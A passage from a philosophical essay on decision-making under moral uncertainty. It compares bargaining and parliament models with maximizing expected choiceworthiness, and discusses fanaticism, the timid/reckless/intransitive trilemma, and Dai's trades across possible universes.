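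Under their rule, Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory has an imaginary agent who owns a share of the principal's resources equal to the principal's credence in the theory. The agents can make contracts with each other or spend their shares as they like. The disagreement point is the outcome in which each agent spends its own share without any agreement. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* presents an earlier and more detailed version of the approach. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to the economic problem of scarce resources, and his agents can trade working time as well as money. For example, an agent who cares most about climate research could buy career hours from one who would rather have money for global health.

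Trade matters when the agents' projects interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can divide her savings between a fertility programme, a contraception programme and malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the fractions that go to each. The values are

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

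anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each agent spent its half on its favourite programme, the effects would cancel out and both theories would value the result at zero. If both agents paid for nets instead, both theories would value the result at 3. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the ordinary Nash product, without exponents, because credence already determines the shares. That product is highest when all the money goes to nets.

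*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an earlier account of the approach, suggests that agents with very unequal resources might refuse such a compromise and spend their money separately. But they could still make a partial deal. If Jane had 80% credence in total utilitarianism, the disagreement point would be worth 6 on that theory and −6 on anti-natalism, and the utilitarian agent would reject spending everything on nets. The Nash solution would put about 56% into fertility and 44% into nets. This is better on both theories than spending separately, because no money goes to programmes that cancel each other out.

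Plant thinks that giving each moral theory its own share of a person's resources limits fanaticism. If a donor has a tiny credence in a religion on which saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life, the agent representing that religion gets only a tiny part of her donations.

#### Resources that one theory doesn't need

When each theory's agent owns a share of the resources, the Nash formula can fail to choose a division between L and B. Suppose the principal controls everything and has 1% credence in L. L's agent owns 1% and B's agent owns 99%, but B's agent only values 5% of the total. L's agent wants the other 94% but has nothing to offer in return, since B is already at its ceiling. B's gain is therefore zero in every acceptable deal, and so is the Nash product.

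Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure. George splits his credence between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and a common-sense view that permits him to donate his savings or buy his dream car. They stipulate that he may donate everything, or donate only the Singer agent's share and spend the rest on the car. They see this as an advantage over MEC, which can make morality very demanding even for someone with little credence in Singer's view.

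By the same reasoning, the principal could leave 94% of resources in a use where they add no value on either B or L. This is hard to accept, and it conflicts with one of the axioms behind the Nash solution, which rules out any agreement if another is better for one party and worse for none. Lloyd requires agreements to meet that standard. Applied here, his requirement allows only a division of 5% for B's use and 95% for L's, at any credence in L above zero and up to 95%. B loses nothing under this division, so L doesn't swamp it.

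#### Lloyd's objection to the Nash solution

Lloyd rejects the Nash solution because it disadvantages theories that are averse to risk. He imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose value on the first theory is the square root of the fraction of the budget that goes to health, while the second theory is linear. On the health theory, 36% of the budget for certain is then as good as a 60% chance of all of it. With the random dictator lottery as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives health only about half the money. Using each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point instead reduces this to about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is cautious. B doesn't lose out in this way when all resources are divided, since its 5% is all it needs, but a theory on which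 value kept rising slowly could.

His alternative uses only the agents' rankings. He considers the agreements that every agent finds at least as good as disagreement, and that can't be made better for one agent without making another worse off. He then measures an agent's satisfaction with an agreement by the fraction of these agreements that the agent doesn't prefer to it, and chooses the agreement that is best for the least satisfied agent. If there are three such agreements, and only one is in every agent's top two, that one wins. Unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, this also works for theories that don't rank gambles by expected value.

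### Choices that cannot be divided

A principal can't take 1% of Gamble and 99% of Share. Both versions of the property approach handle such choices by holding a lottery to pick which agent decides. Each agent's chance of winning equals the principal's credence in its theory, and the agents can make contracts before the draw.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded mine that has giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves some of each. The principal has equal credence in Singer's view, on which all the animals count equally, and in Shelly Kagan's view, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

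| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Even lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both views, so both agents agree to it whoever wins the draw. If Share, Gamble and Hedge were available and credence in L were 1%, the agents would agree on Hedge for the same reason.

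When the agents can't agree on a single option, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the principal either hold the lottery or take the option that the lottery is most likely to pick. They don't choose between these methods, and they disagree about holding the lottery. In a case where the principal has 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, one of them finds a 10% chance of pushing him plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". If only Share and Gamble are available, the two methods give the same results as the two versions of the parliament, so a principal that takes the most likely option switches entirely from Share to Gamble when its credence in L passes 50%.

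Lloyd uses a separate lottery for each indivisible unit of a resource. If a principal had thousands of star systems to assign, each theory's share would almost certainly be close to the principal's credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's random dictator instead uses one lottery for everything. Separate lotteries don't help with Gamble, because it is a single choice.

Lloyd's agents can also insure each other against chance events. In one example, a principal with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more later. On the first theory, one possible use of the later units would be terrible. Its agent lets the other agent spend all 100 units now in return for control over about 75 of the later units if they arrive. The trade raises the expected value from 0 to about 36 on the first theory and from 100 to about 115 on the second.

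But Lloyd thinks that if the extra units do arrive, the principal should follow the contract the agents would have made had they known this from the start. The first theory's agent then controls only about 55 units. With this revision included, the plan's expected value is about −33 on the first theory, which is worse than having no contract. The same could happen with a lottery over control. An agent might give up influence over the safe share in return for a larger part of the winnings, and then lose some of that part because the principal won.

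### Objections to proportional shares

The intuition behind Proportionality may be a bias. Lloyd notes that savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, while savers offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four fifths into stocks. These savers seem to follow a crude habit of spreading money evenly across the available funds, and the wish to divide donations could come from the same habit. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but this is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't share his intuition.

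Another objection is that we shouldn't handle moral uncertainty by giving each theory a share of the budget, since nobody should handle ordinary uncertainty that way. Lloyd replies that someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect the results to average out, which gives her a reason to maximize expected value. Moral errors don't average out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every choice of the same kind. This difference matters less for Gamble, since the principal takes its 20% chance only once and the result can't average out either.

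Lloyd answers the charge that his theory is too complicated by arguing that MEC also needs extra rules for theories that are hard to compare, that a rule can be correct without being easy to follow, and that people could use a simpler procedure that comes close to it. His theory can at least be used to decide when moral research is worth the resources it uses. Each agent is certain that its own theory is true, so it expects research to prove it right and leave it with everything. In the division of all resources, L's agent would therefore give up as much as 5% of the total for an infallible answer. B's agent would give up nothing, because it already has all it needs.

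The most serious objection is that bargaining ignores real differences in stakes. If a principal moves its credence from a theory to a version with stakes a hundred times higher, the agents own the same shares and make the same deals. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this insensitivity as protection against fanaticism, but it is a defect if stakes can be compared between theories. Lloyd's preferred response is to deny that they can. When people say that killing animals would be much worse if animals had rights, he takes them to mean that its wrongness would be a much larger fraction of the wrongness of killing a human, which is a comparison within each theory.

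He also denies that two versions of utilitarianism must agree about the value of human welfare if they differ only over whether animals count. One version permits harming a human to benefit animals and the other does not, so he thinks they disagree about how to treat humans. But they still agree on every choice that affects only humans. Anyone who thinks this agreement is enough to put both versions on a common scale will think the property approach leaves out information the principal has.

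## Choosing between separate bargains and one overall bargain

A bargaining rule has no common unit for stakes, but it can still account for which decisions matter most to each theory, as long as the theories can trade concessions on one decision for concessions on another. Its recommendations may therefore depend on whether the principal settles its decisions one at a time or all together.

### Jenny's two choices

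Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two independent decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. The first number in each cell is the value on utilitarianism, and the second is the value on the common-sense theory:

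| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny holds a separate Nash bargain for each decision, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point. Each bargain has only two options, which the theories rank in opposite orders, so the solution is a lottery weighted by credence. Jenny tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where the money goes. The expected value is zero on both theories, but she has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, an outcome worth −9 on both theories.

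If she instead treats the two decisions as one choice among four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. This option follows each theory on the decision where that theory's stakes are higher, and it is worth 9 on both theories.

A parliament that can't trade votes across decisions has the same problem. With 51 delegates for utilitarianism and 49 for the common-sense theory, the option with the most votes wins under the amended rule, so Jenny kills the one and funds the work on extinction. If the delegates consider both decisions together, they compare the compromise with a lottery worth 0.2 on utilitarianism and −0.2 on the common-sense theory, and they all vote for the compromise.

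Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate treatment a small-world model and the combined one a grander-world model. Nobody can use the most fundamental model, which would cover everything the principal might ever do, so a practical rule has to give roughly the same answers in small models as in large ones. MEC does this as long as the theories agree that the decisions are separable, but the Nash rule does not. If the numbers in the table share a unit, letting two die beats killing one by 19 to 1, and reducing extinction risk beats helping the homeless by the same margin, whether Jenny considers the decisions together or apart.

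MEC has this advantage when it uses real comparisons between theories. If Jenny normalizes the theories by variance within each decision, both decisions are ties. If she normalizes over all four options together, she gets the compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that normalized versions of MEC also have a small-worlds problem.

### Dominated sequences and unmanageable bargains

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma for the parliament. If it makes narrow decisions separately, it can end up with a sequence of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available sequence. For example, suppose a principal has equal credence in three theories and faces three proposals. Each proposal lowers choiceworthiness by 10 according to one theory, a different one each time, and raises it by 1 according to the other two. If the parliament votes on them separately, each proposal passes with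 two thirds of the votes, and the total change is 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 according to every theory. Rejecting all three would have left the total at zero, and the delegates would have agreed to do so in a single bargain.

Bundling more decisions together reduces the problem, which disappears if the parliament convenes only once and settles every decision the principal will ever make. But Newberry and Ord think this bargain would be too complex to offer much practical guidance. They trace the dilemma to the same feature that protects the parliament from fanaticism, which is that a theory's number of delegates depends only on credence. When the parliament considers one decision in isolation, the number of delegates therefore doesn't reflect how much higher the stakes are under one theory than under another. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, for decisions with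 significant moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite boundary, which they call decisionism. A bargain should cover all the plans the principal can decide on now. Jenny can now decide on any of the four combinations, so she should hold one bargain and choose the compromise. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the unmanageable bargain never arises, except perhaps for people close to death.

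This handles Jenny's case well, and the boundary isn't arbitrary. But it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead the principal can plan. If Jenny could consider only one decision at a time, she would end up with the two coins again under decisionism. And theories can still lose out when decisions fall on different sides of the boundary.

Lloyd allows agents to make contracts about later decisions. In one of his examples, a principal with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. The best project according to the first theory is available only now, and the best according to the second is available only later. If each theory's agent spends half the money each time, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the first theory's agent controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

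### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

In these trades, theories exchange influence over one decision for influence over another that the principal will also face. Theories might also trade influence across possible states of the world, only one of which is real. In 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, argued that such trades could leave total utilitarianism with very little influence in a universe like ours.

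Dai imagines two people. Tom is a total utilitarian who gives almost as much weight to the distant future as to the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Neither knows how much computation the universe can support in total, which is a measure of how much life and thought there could be. They think there is a 50% chance that the limit is about 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it is at least 3^^^3. The second number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s.

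They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Eve expects to gain $450,000 and Tom expects to lose the same amount. He accepts because money is much more valuable to him in the large universe, where it might slightly raise the chance that humanity's future goes well.

Dai then applies this to a moral parliament. Delegates for theories like Tom's would trade votes in small universes for votes in large ones, and the other delegates would accept. Dai says our best guess is that the universe is the small one. So if a principal's parliament was active before physicists reached that conclusion, it should now be controlled by delegates who care little about "astronomical waste", the value lost when resources that could support good lives go unused. This puzzled Dai, who still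 seemed to care about astronomical waste even assuming a limit of 10¹²⁰ operations.

### Trading away a say over Share and Gamble

We can apply Dai's argument to L and B. Suppose the principal doesn't yet know whether the universe is small or has 1,000 times as many resources, and thinks the two are equally likely. In either case, the principal will have to choose between a guaranteed tenth of the resources and a 20% chance of controlling them all. On L, the stakes are 1,000 times higher in the large universe. On B, the stakes are the same in both, because a tenth of either universe is enough to reach the ceiling.

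Take each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point again. If the theories bargain separately about each universe, the chance of Gamble equals credence in L, as before. If they hold one bargain covering both, the Nash solution is as follows:

| Credence in L | Chance of Gamble in either universe, separate bargains | Chance of Gamble in the small universe, one bargain | Chance of Gamble in the large universe, one bargain |
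|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Moving a percentage point of Gamble's chance from the small universe to the large one leaves B no worse off, while L gains 1,000 times what it gives up. L's agent therefore trades away all its influence in the small universe. L keeps some influence there only if the principal's credence in L is above about 99.9%.

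A principal with 90% credence in L that later learns it is in the small universe would therefore take Share for certain. Under MEC, it would take Gamble in both universes if K in the small universe were above 0.89, and planning in advance would make no difference. L controls the choice under MEC because its stakes are high, but under bargaining those same stakes give L's agent a reason to trade that control away.

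The large universe doesn't have to be likely. Suppose it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being real but contains a trillion times as many resources. At 1% credence in L, the bargain would then be to take Gamble for certain in the large universe and Share for certain in the small one. L's agent almost certainly ends up with no influence, but L still ranks the deal far above keeping a 1% say in both. L's agent accepts this gamble with its own influence over the principal because of the same risk neutrality that makes L favour Gamble.

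If some possible universe offered infinite value, L's agent would trade all its influence in finite universes for even a little in that one. The agent of a theory on which value grows faster than resources could still outbid it for influence in the largest universes.

### Does a deal that nobody made still count?

The principal in the small universe may never have considered such a bargain. L's agent has received nothing in return, and never will if the large universe doesn't exist. Dai asked whether the principal should still follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which universe it was in, as updateless decision theory recommends. Dai was unsure, partly because the conclusion is so counterintuitive and partly because nobody had worked out how to apply the theory to humans.

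All bargains between moral theories are imaginary, including the one under which Jenny should let two people die, so the fact that Tom's is imaginary isn't enough reason to reject it. Someone who accepts Jenny's bargain but rejects Tom's has to explain why theories should bargain with the information the principal has now rather than the information it had earlier.

Lloyd's account provides such an explanation. He counts contracts that the principal ignored. In his example with two rounds of spending, the second theory's agent should control all the later money even if the principal wrongly failed to spend the earlier money as agreed. But, as with his insurance contracts, he revises these contracts to fit the principal's present evidence, so that the "dead hand" of past evidence doesn't bind the principal. If Tom had known that the universe was small, he wouldn't have promised Eve anything.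 L therefore keeps a say in proportion to the principal's credence in it.

A principal that always recalculates with its latest evidence can lose a trade that every theory favors. In the case with two equally likely universes and 90% credence in L, the single bargain is better in expectation than separate bargains according to both L and B. But this principal can't deliver it, because it will cancel L's concession if the universe proves small. Lloyd's agents believe, when they bargain, that the principal will strictly enforce contracts about later choices. Like the parliament's delegates under the amended rule, they are mistaken about how the principal will use their agreement.

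Lloyd's rule also leaves open a question Dai raises about the future. Physicists may still be wrong about how much computation is possible, so such deals between the theories could start today. To get the benefits, the principal must commit to honouring the deals after it learns more.

One reader replied to Dai that a parliament should make its agreements depend on what it discovers, rather than simply hand power from one group of delegates to another. But Tom and Eve's deal already does this. Both sides want Tom to lose his influence if the universe is small, so making the agreement conditional doesn't protect him.

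### Changes in moral belief

Honouring old bargains is harder to defend when the principal has changed its mind about morality. Suppose its credence in L was 10% at the time of the bargain and is now 90%. If the bargain is still binding, the principal must follow a theory it has mostly abandoned.

Lloyd applies the same rule to credences as to evidence. To decide what to do now, the principal imagines that it has always had its present credences, and gives each agent a matching share of its resources in every past decision. If the principal has lost most of its confidence in a theory, that theory's agent loses most of what other agents owed it. This prevents abandoned theories from controlling the principal, but an agent also can't rely on getting something in return for a concession.

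Another reply to Dai was that the delegates could negotiate over complete policies, with a separate branch for each way the principal's credences might change, weighted by the probability of that change. The parliament could then respond to moral learning without breaking its agreements, but this single bargain would be even harder to work out than the one Newberry and Ord consider intractable.

Discovering that the universe is small gives no evidence against L, so a principal that was 90% confident in L before the discovery should be just as confident afterwards. Yet if Dai's argument is right, the principal should now act as though L hardly mattered. This is a good reason to doubt the bargain, even though making it was the right choice according to L.

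### Is this a problem only for the parliament?

Some readers took Dai's conclusion as a reason to reject the parliamentary model. Dai also became more sceptical of the model, but argued that the difficulty extends to other rules. If theories can't trade, the principal will probably sometimes choose an option even though an available alternative is at least as good according to every theory and better according to some. If they can trade, linear theories will trade away their influence in small universes.

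This dilemma arises for any rule that gives each theory a fixed amount of influence based on the principal's credence, such as the property approach or variance normalization over all the universes the principal might have been in. MEC with real comparisons avoids it because it doesn't fix each theory's influence. If a plan maximizes expected choiceworthiness, no trade could make it better in expectation on every theory. But under MEC, L's influence depends on K, which brings back swamping.

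Another reply is that no deals are necessary. A philanthropist who divides her money between present and long-term causes should give more to long-term causes if the universe turns out to be large, because each dollar spent on them would then do more good. MEC follows the same reasoning, so it shifts influence in the same direction as Tom and Eve's deal, but not necessarily by as much. For example, if K is already 10,000 in the small universe, L still swamps B there at 1% credence.

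Another objection is that the principal might be unable to keep its side of the bargain. In a large universe, the deal might require enormous sacrifices for the long-term future, and a person who tried to make them might become too exhausted to do useful work. If L's agent can't get what it was promised, it has less reason to give up influence in the small universe.

### Influence in other universes

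In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the argument for trading influence away, and looks for other sources of value much greater than anything our universe can contain. Our universe might be a simulation running in a far richer one, and our descendants might be able to leave it or influence what happens outside. Beings elsewhere might also base their actions on predictions of our decisions. If so, our actions could matter enormously on L even though our universe is small, and L's agent would be less willing to trade away its influence here.

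Dai doesn't recommend acting on these possibilities now. They involve philosophical questions, and we can't expect experience to give us feedback on our answers, so mistakes would be easy to make and hard to notice. Dai concludes that civilization should get better at philosophy before it has to make such decisions, partly by developing AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical errors.

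If larger universes actually exist, trades with them might be real, and not only a hypothetical past agreement between the theories. *Universes can specialize* (2026) considers people whose values are linear in resources and suggests that each universe should produce whatever it has a comparative advantage in producing. The parties can't communicate, so each would have to work out what the others would do. One reader objected that goods made in another universe are useless to people who can never receive them. The author replied that the basic case depends on caring about what exists in other universes.

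Total utilitarianism meets that condition, since it counts happy lives wherever they are. L's agent could then give up influence here in return for influence in a universe that really exists, rather than one that only might have existed. The principal would still need some reason to believe that such universes exist and that someone in them is keeping the other side of the bargain. Without such a reason, a principal that lets B decide between Share and Gamble has given up L's influence here for a return it can't confirm.

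## Checking the costs of preventing domination

Every way of keeping L from swamping B has had some drawback, such as circular preferences, a hidden difference in stakes, or a bargain that fails once the principal learns more. Beckstead and Thomas show that some drawback is unavoidable, because any ranking of gambles must have one of three features that almost everyone finds hard to accept.

### The devil's trades

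In their example, a dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and the devil repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
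| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent because it offers ten times as many years for a slightly lower chance of getting them. But after 50,000 trades, she has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost no chance of any extra life, and she dies that night.

A rule for ranking gambles can respond in three ways:

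- A reckless rule ranks the last ticket above the first. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, since it favours any chance above zero if the finite payoff is large enough.
- A timid rule rejects one of the trades. At some point, no finite increase in the payoff makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- An intransitive rule ranks each ticket above the one before, but does not rank the last above the first.

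Every rule must be timid, reckless or intransitive. If a rule isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a small drop in probability, and a finite number of small drops can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the rule is also transitive, it must rank the gamble at the end of this sequence above the sure payoff at the start, which makes it reckless.

L is reckless and B is timid. Timidity has other drawbacks besides turning down good trades. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This seems much better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, which seems better again. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A rule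 that ranks this no higher than the original raffle must reject one of the changes. Yet each change multiplies the lives saved in the likely case by ten and saves only one fewer life in a case 99 times less likely.

Timid rules also favour some long shots. In another example from the same paper, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the records hide terrible suffering. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has a ceiling and the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that the first policy adds almost nothing, so a rule with such a ceiling may recommend the second.

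*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, suggests discounting small probabilities twice, and treats the drop in the probability of survival at each trade as below the threshold. But 50,000 such drops add up to near-certain death. Anyone who ignores them all needs some other reason to stop trading, and when she stops, she will have to turn down an offer much like the one she just accepted.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, a 2024 essay replying to the paradox, argues that we can set decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, as people have done for most of history. This is a reasonable response to cases involving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, but it helps less with Share and Gamble, where the probabilities are ordinary and the principal still has to choose.

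### How each remedy responds

Suppose there is no limit to the resources a principal might control, and it has 1% credence in L and 99% in B. The rules then respond as follows:

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| MEC with a fixed K | Reckless |
| Normalization, with one scale for all choices | Reckless, or timid if the scale gives L no weight |
| Normalization, with a new scale for each choice | Timid here; can be intransitive with three theories |
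| Ceiling on utility | Timid |
| Trimming 5% of credence from each end | Timid here; reckless if enough credence in L survives trimming |
| My Favourite Theory | Timid here; reckless if L is the favourite |
| Moral parliament, voting on two options at a time | Timid here; can be intransitive with three theories |
| Ranking by Nash product, with a fixed disagreement point | Reckless, but only for vast payoffs |

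Normalizing once for all choices only raises the payoff at which recklessness begins. It fixes the weight of L relative to B, and at any fixed weight above zero, a large enough payoff on L will outweigh B.

The Nash product postpones it much further. Suppose disagreement leaves the principal with nothing, and its safe share already reaches B's ceiling. A chance q of getting N times that share then has q × Nᵖ times the product of the safe share, where p is credence in L. At 1% credence, a 10% chance ranks higher only if N exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. (A bargain between the theories would usually settle on a lottery between the two options instead.)

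### From factual to moral uncertainty

A principal might decide that timidity is the lesser evil and still be unable to act on that conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas make three assumptions. Each moral theory the principal takes seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the principal. And if every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, the principal does too, with a strict preference if any of the theories has one. A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, about combining the preferences of different people, then implies that the principal's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

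u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are above zero, so if any one theory's function is unbounded, the sum is normally unbounded too, and the principal is reckless. The exception is when theories cancel out, as L and R would with equal weights.

This argument doesn't assume that anyone can compare stakes between theories, so denying such comparisons doesn't avoid it. But it also doesn't determine the size of the weights. Gustafsson points out that many sets of weights satisfy the assumptions, and considers the choice between them arbitrary. A principal could choose weights that make K equal to 1 and keep Share. The theorem implies only that, for any chance above zero, the principal would give up that share for that chance of some larger prize.

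My Favourite Theory avoids recklessness by rejecting both expected utility for the principal and the requirement to follow the theories when they are unanimous. A principal that keeps both assumptions can avoid recklessness only by giving zero credence to unbounded theories, apart from the exceptional cases.

### Losing on every theory

Rules that avoid comparing stakes have a further problem when the principal expects to learn more about morality. In Gustafsson's example, a person has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper with a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between going up, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and going down, worth 4 on both.

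Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up whatever she reads. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. By the same reasoning, it is worth 3.4 on the second theory. Always going down is worth 4 on both theories.

L and B can lead a principal into the same trap. Suppose the principal has equal credence in each and expects evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. If the evidence supports L, the principal will choose between Share and Gamble. If the evidence supports B, the principal will choose between a guaranteed 5% of all resources and a 95% chance of controlling everything. The guaranteed 5% is slightly better under B, by 1 to 0.95, while the 95% chance is better under L, by 0.95K to 0.05K.

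| Plan | Expected value on L | Expected value on B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble if the evidence supports L, guaranteed 5% if it supports B | 0.14K | 0.68 |
| Share if the evidence supports L, 95% chance if it supports B | 0.44K | 0.97 |

A principal that always follows the more probable theory adopts the first plan, although the second is better on both theories. It follows each theory in the choice where little is at stake on that theory. MEC never recommends this combination, because it recommends Gamble in the first choice only if K is above about 5.3, and the guaranteed 5% in the second only if K is below about 0.08.

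Gustafsson shows that the objection also applies to the Borda rule and to normalization by range or variance when the principal rescales for each choice. With two options, these methods all follow the more probable theory. Separate Nash bargains that use each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point do better in this example but still lose on both theories, with expected values of 0.26K and about 0.80.

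The example may seem contrived, because the evidence determines which choice the principal faces. In a more complex version, chance alone decides which theory has more to lose. The safe option is worth 6 on both theories, while the risky one is worth 7 on one and 1 on the other. With the same change in credence, My Favourite Theory's plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, less than the 6 from always playing safe.

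Another reply is that the principal should choose a plan in advance and stick to it, which does avoid the loss. But Gustafsson objects that the principal must then ignore moral evidence it receives later, and that the moment of planning has no more authority than the moment of choice. Normalizing over all the plans available at the start has a similar defect, since options the principal can no longer take would affect what it should do now.

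One could also question the 60% figure. Before she reads the paper, the person thinks it equally likely to support either theory, so perhaps she should use 50% when she evaluates her plans on each theory. Gustafsson answers that if plans are evaluated this way, MEC would sometimes violate a ban on losing plans even where stakes are comparable.

MEC avoids the problem as long as the principal keeps the same exchange rate between theories, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson therefore suggests that MEC might still be the best approach, although he thinks its comparisons are probably arbitrary. He also raises the possibility that rationality requires moral certainty, which would be little help to someone in doubt. A principal that expects to learn more thus has a good reason to pick some K and keep it, but L can then swamp B if enough resources turn out to be within reach.

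### Uncertainty about the rule

A principal that adopts a cap may still not be sure that capping is right. Baker argues that the imbalance between high-stakes and low-stakes theories then returns one level up, as an imbalance between decision rules. In his earlier example, a theory with a credence of one in 100,000 values an extreme option at a million. Baker scores the options by their expected choiceworthiness under MEC and by their expected utility under a rule with a ceiling of 100:

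| | MEC | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modest option | 10 | 9.97 |
| Extreme option, worth a million on the improbable theory | 15 | 5 |
| Extreme option, worth an infinite amount on that theory | infinite | 5 |

If the principal averages these scores, weighted by its credence in each rule, MEC gains influence as the stakes rise. With a payoff of a billion, the extreme option scores about 10,005 under MEC, and a credence of about 0.05% in MEC is enough to decide the choice. With an infinite payoff, any credence above zero is enough.

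The same happens with Share and Gamble. Suppose K is 10,000, credence in L is 1%, and the alternative to MEC caps the value of each outcome at 100. MEC then favours Gamble by about 9.2, and the capped rule favours Share by about 1.6. Weighting these scores by credence favours Gamble if credence in MEC is above about 15%. If K is a million, a credence in MEC of about 0.16% is enough. The principal could cap these scores too, but it might also be unsure about the second cap, and so on without end.

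Baker argues that anyone who ignores MEC needs to justify doing so. He doesn't conclude that the principal must follow MEC, because there is no agreed way to combine decision rules. He compares the case to the choice between causal and evidential decision theory, two rival theories of rational choice. Some philosophers argue that we should follow evidential decision theory when the stakes are much higher according to that theory, even if we find causal decision theory more probable.

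A blogger goes further. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, asks us to suppose there is a 50% chance that value is bounded, and to compare three offers:

- 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- A one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

Ten billion units seem better than 50,000 at the same odds. If value is unbounded and we maximize its expectation, the chance of infinite value is better than the ten billion units and so, by transitivity, better than the 50,000. The post extends the argument to views that ignore small probabilities, and to people who think fanaticism has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of being true.

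In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor objects that value can't be counted the way apples can, and that even if it could, different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we don't need a shared unit and only have to judge that creating 10,000 people on a bounded view is less good than creating a vastly larger number on an unbounded one.

That judgment is a comparison between theories, so a sceptic about such comparisons will reject it. A principal that normalizes might even judge the opposite, since 10 trillion lives can be a tiny part of the range on an unbounded view. The argument therefore works best against someone who already compares stakes as MEC requires. Its author doubts that it extends to conflicts between consequentialism and deontology, and leaves open whether some view with incommensurable units could escape it.

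#### Following the true rule

Baker describes one way to end the regress, which he calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, people who are unsure which decision rule is true should follow the true one, and there is no further rule for dealing with their doubt. If the true rule has a cap, a principal with some credence in MEC should still follow it.

To use this reply, a defender of the capped rule would also have to show that moral uncertainty is a matter of practical rationality, that one decision theory covers both factual and moral doubt, and that this theory isn't fanatical. They would have to reject externalism about morality, since otherwise the principal should follow the true moral theory and not hedge. It is hard to see why doubt about morality should affect what we ought to do when doubt about decision rules should not. Baker leaves this to future research. Even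 if the reply succeeds, it does not help a principal find out which rule is true.

### The case for accepting swamping

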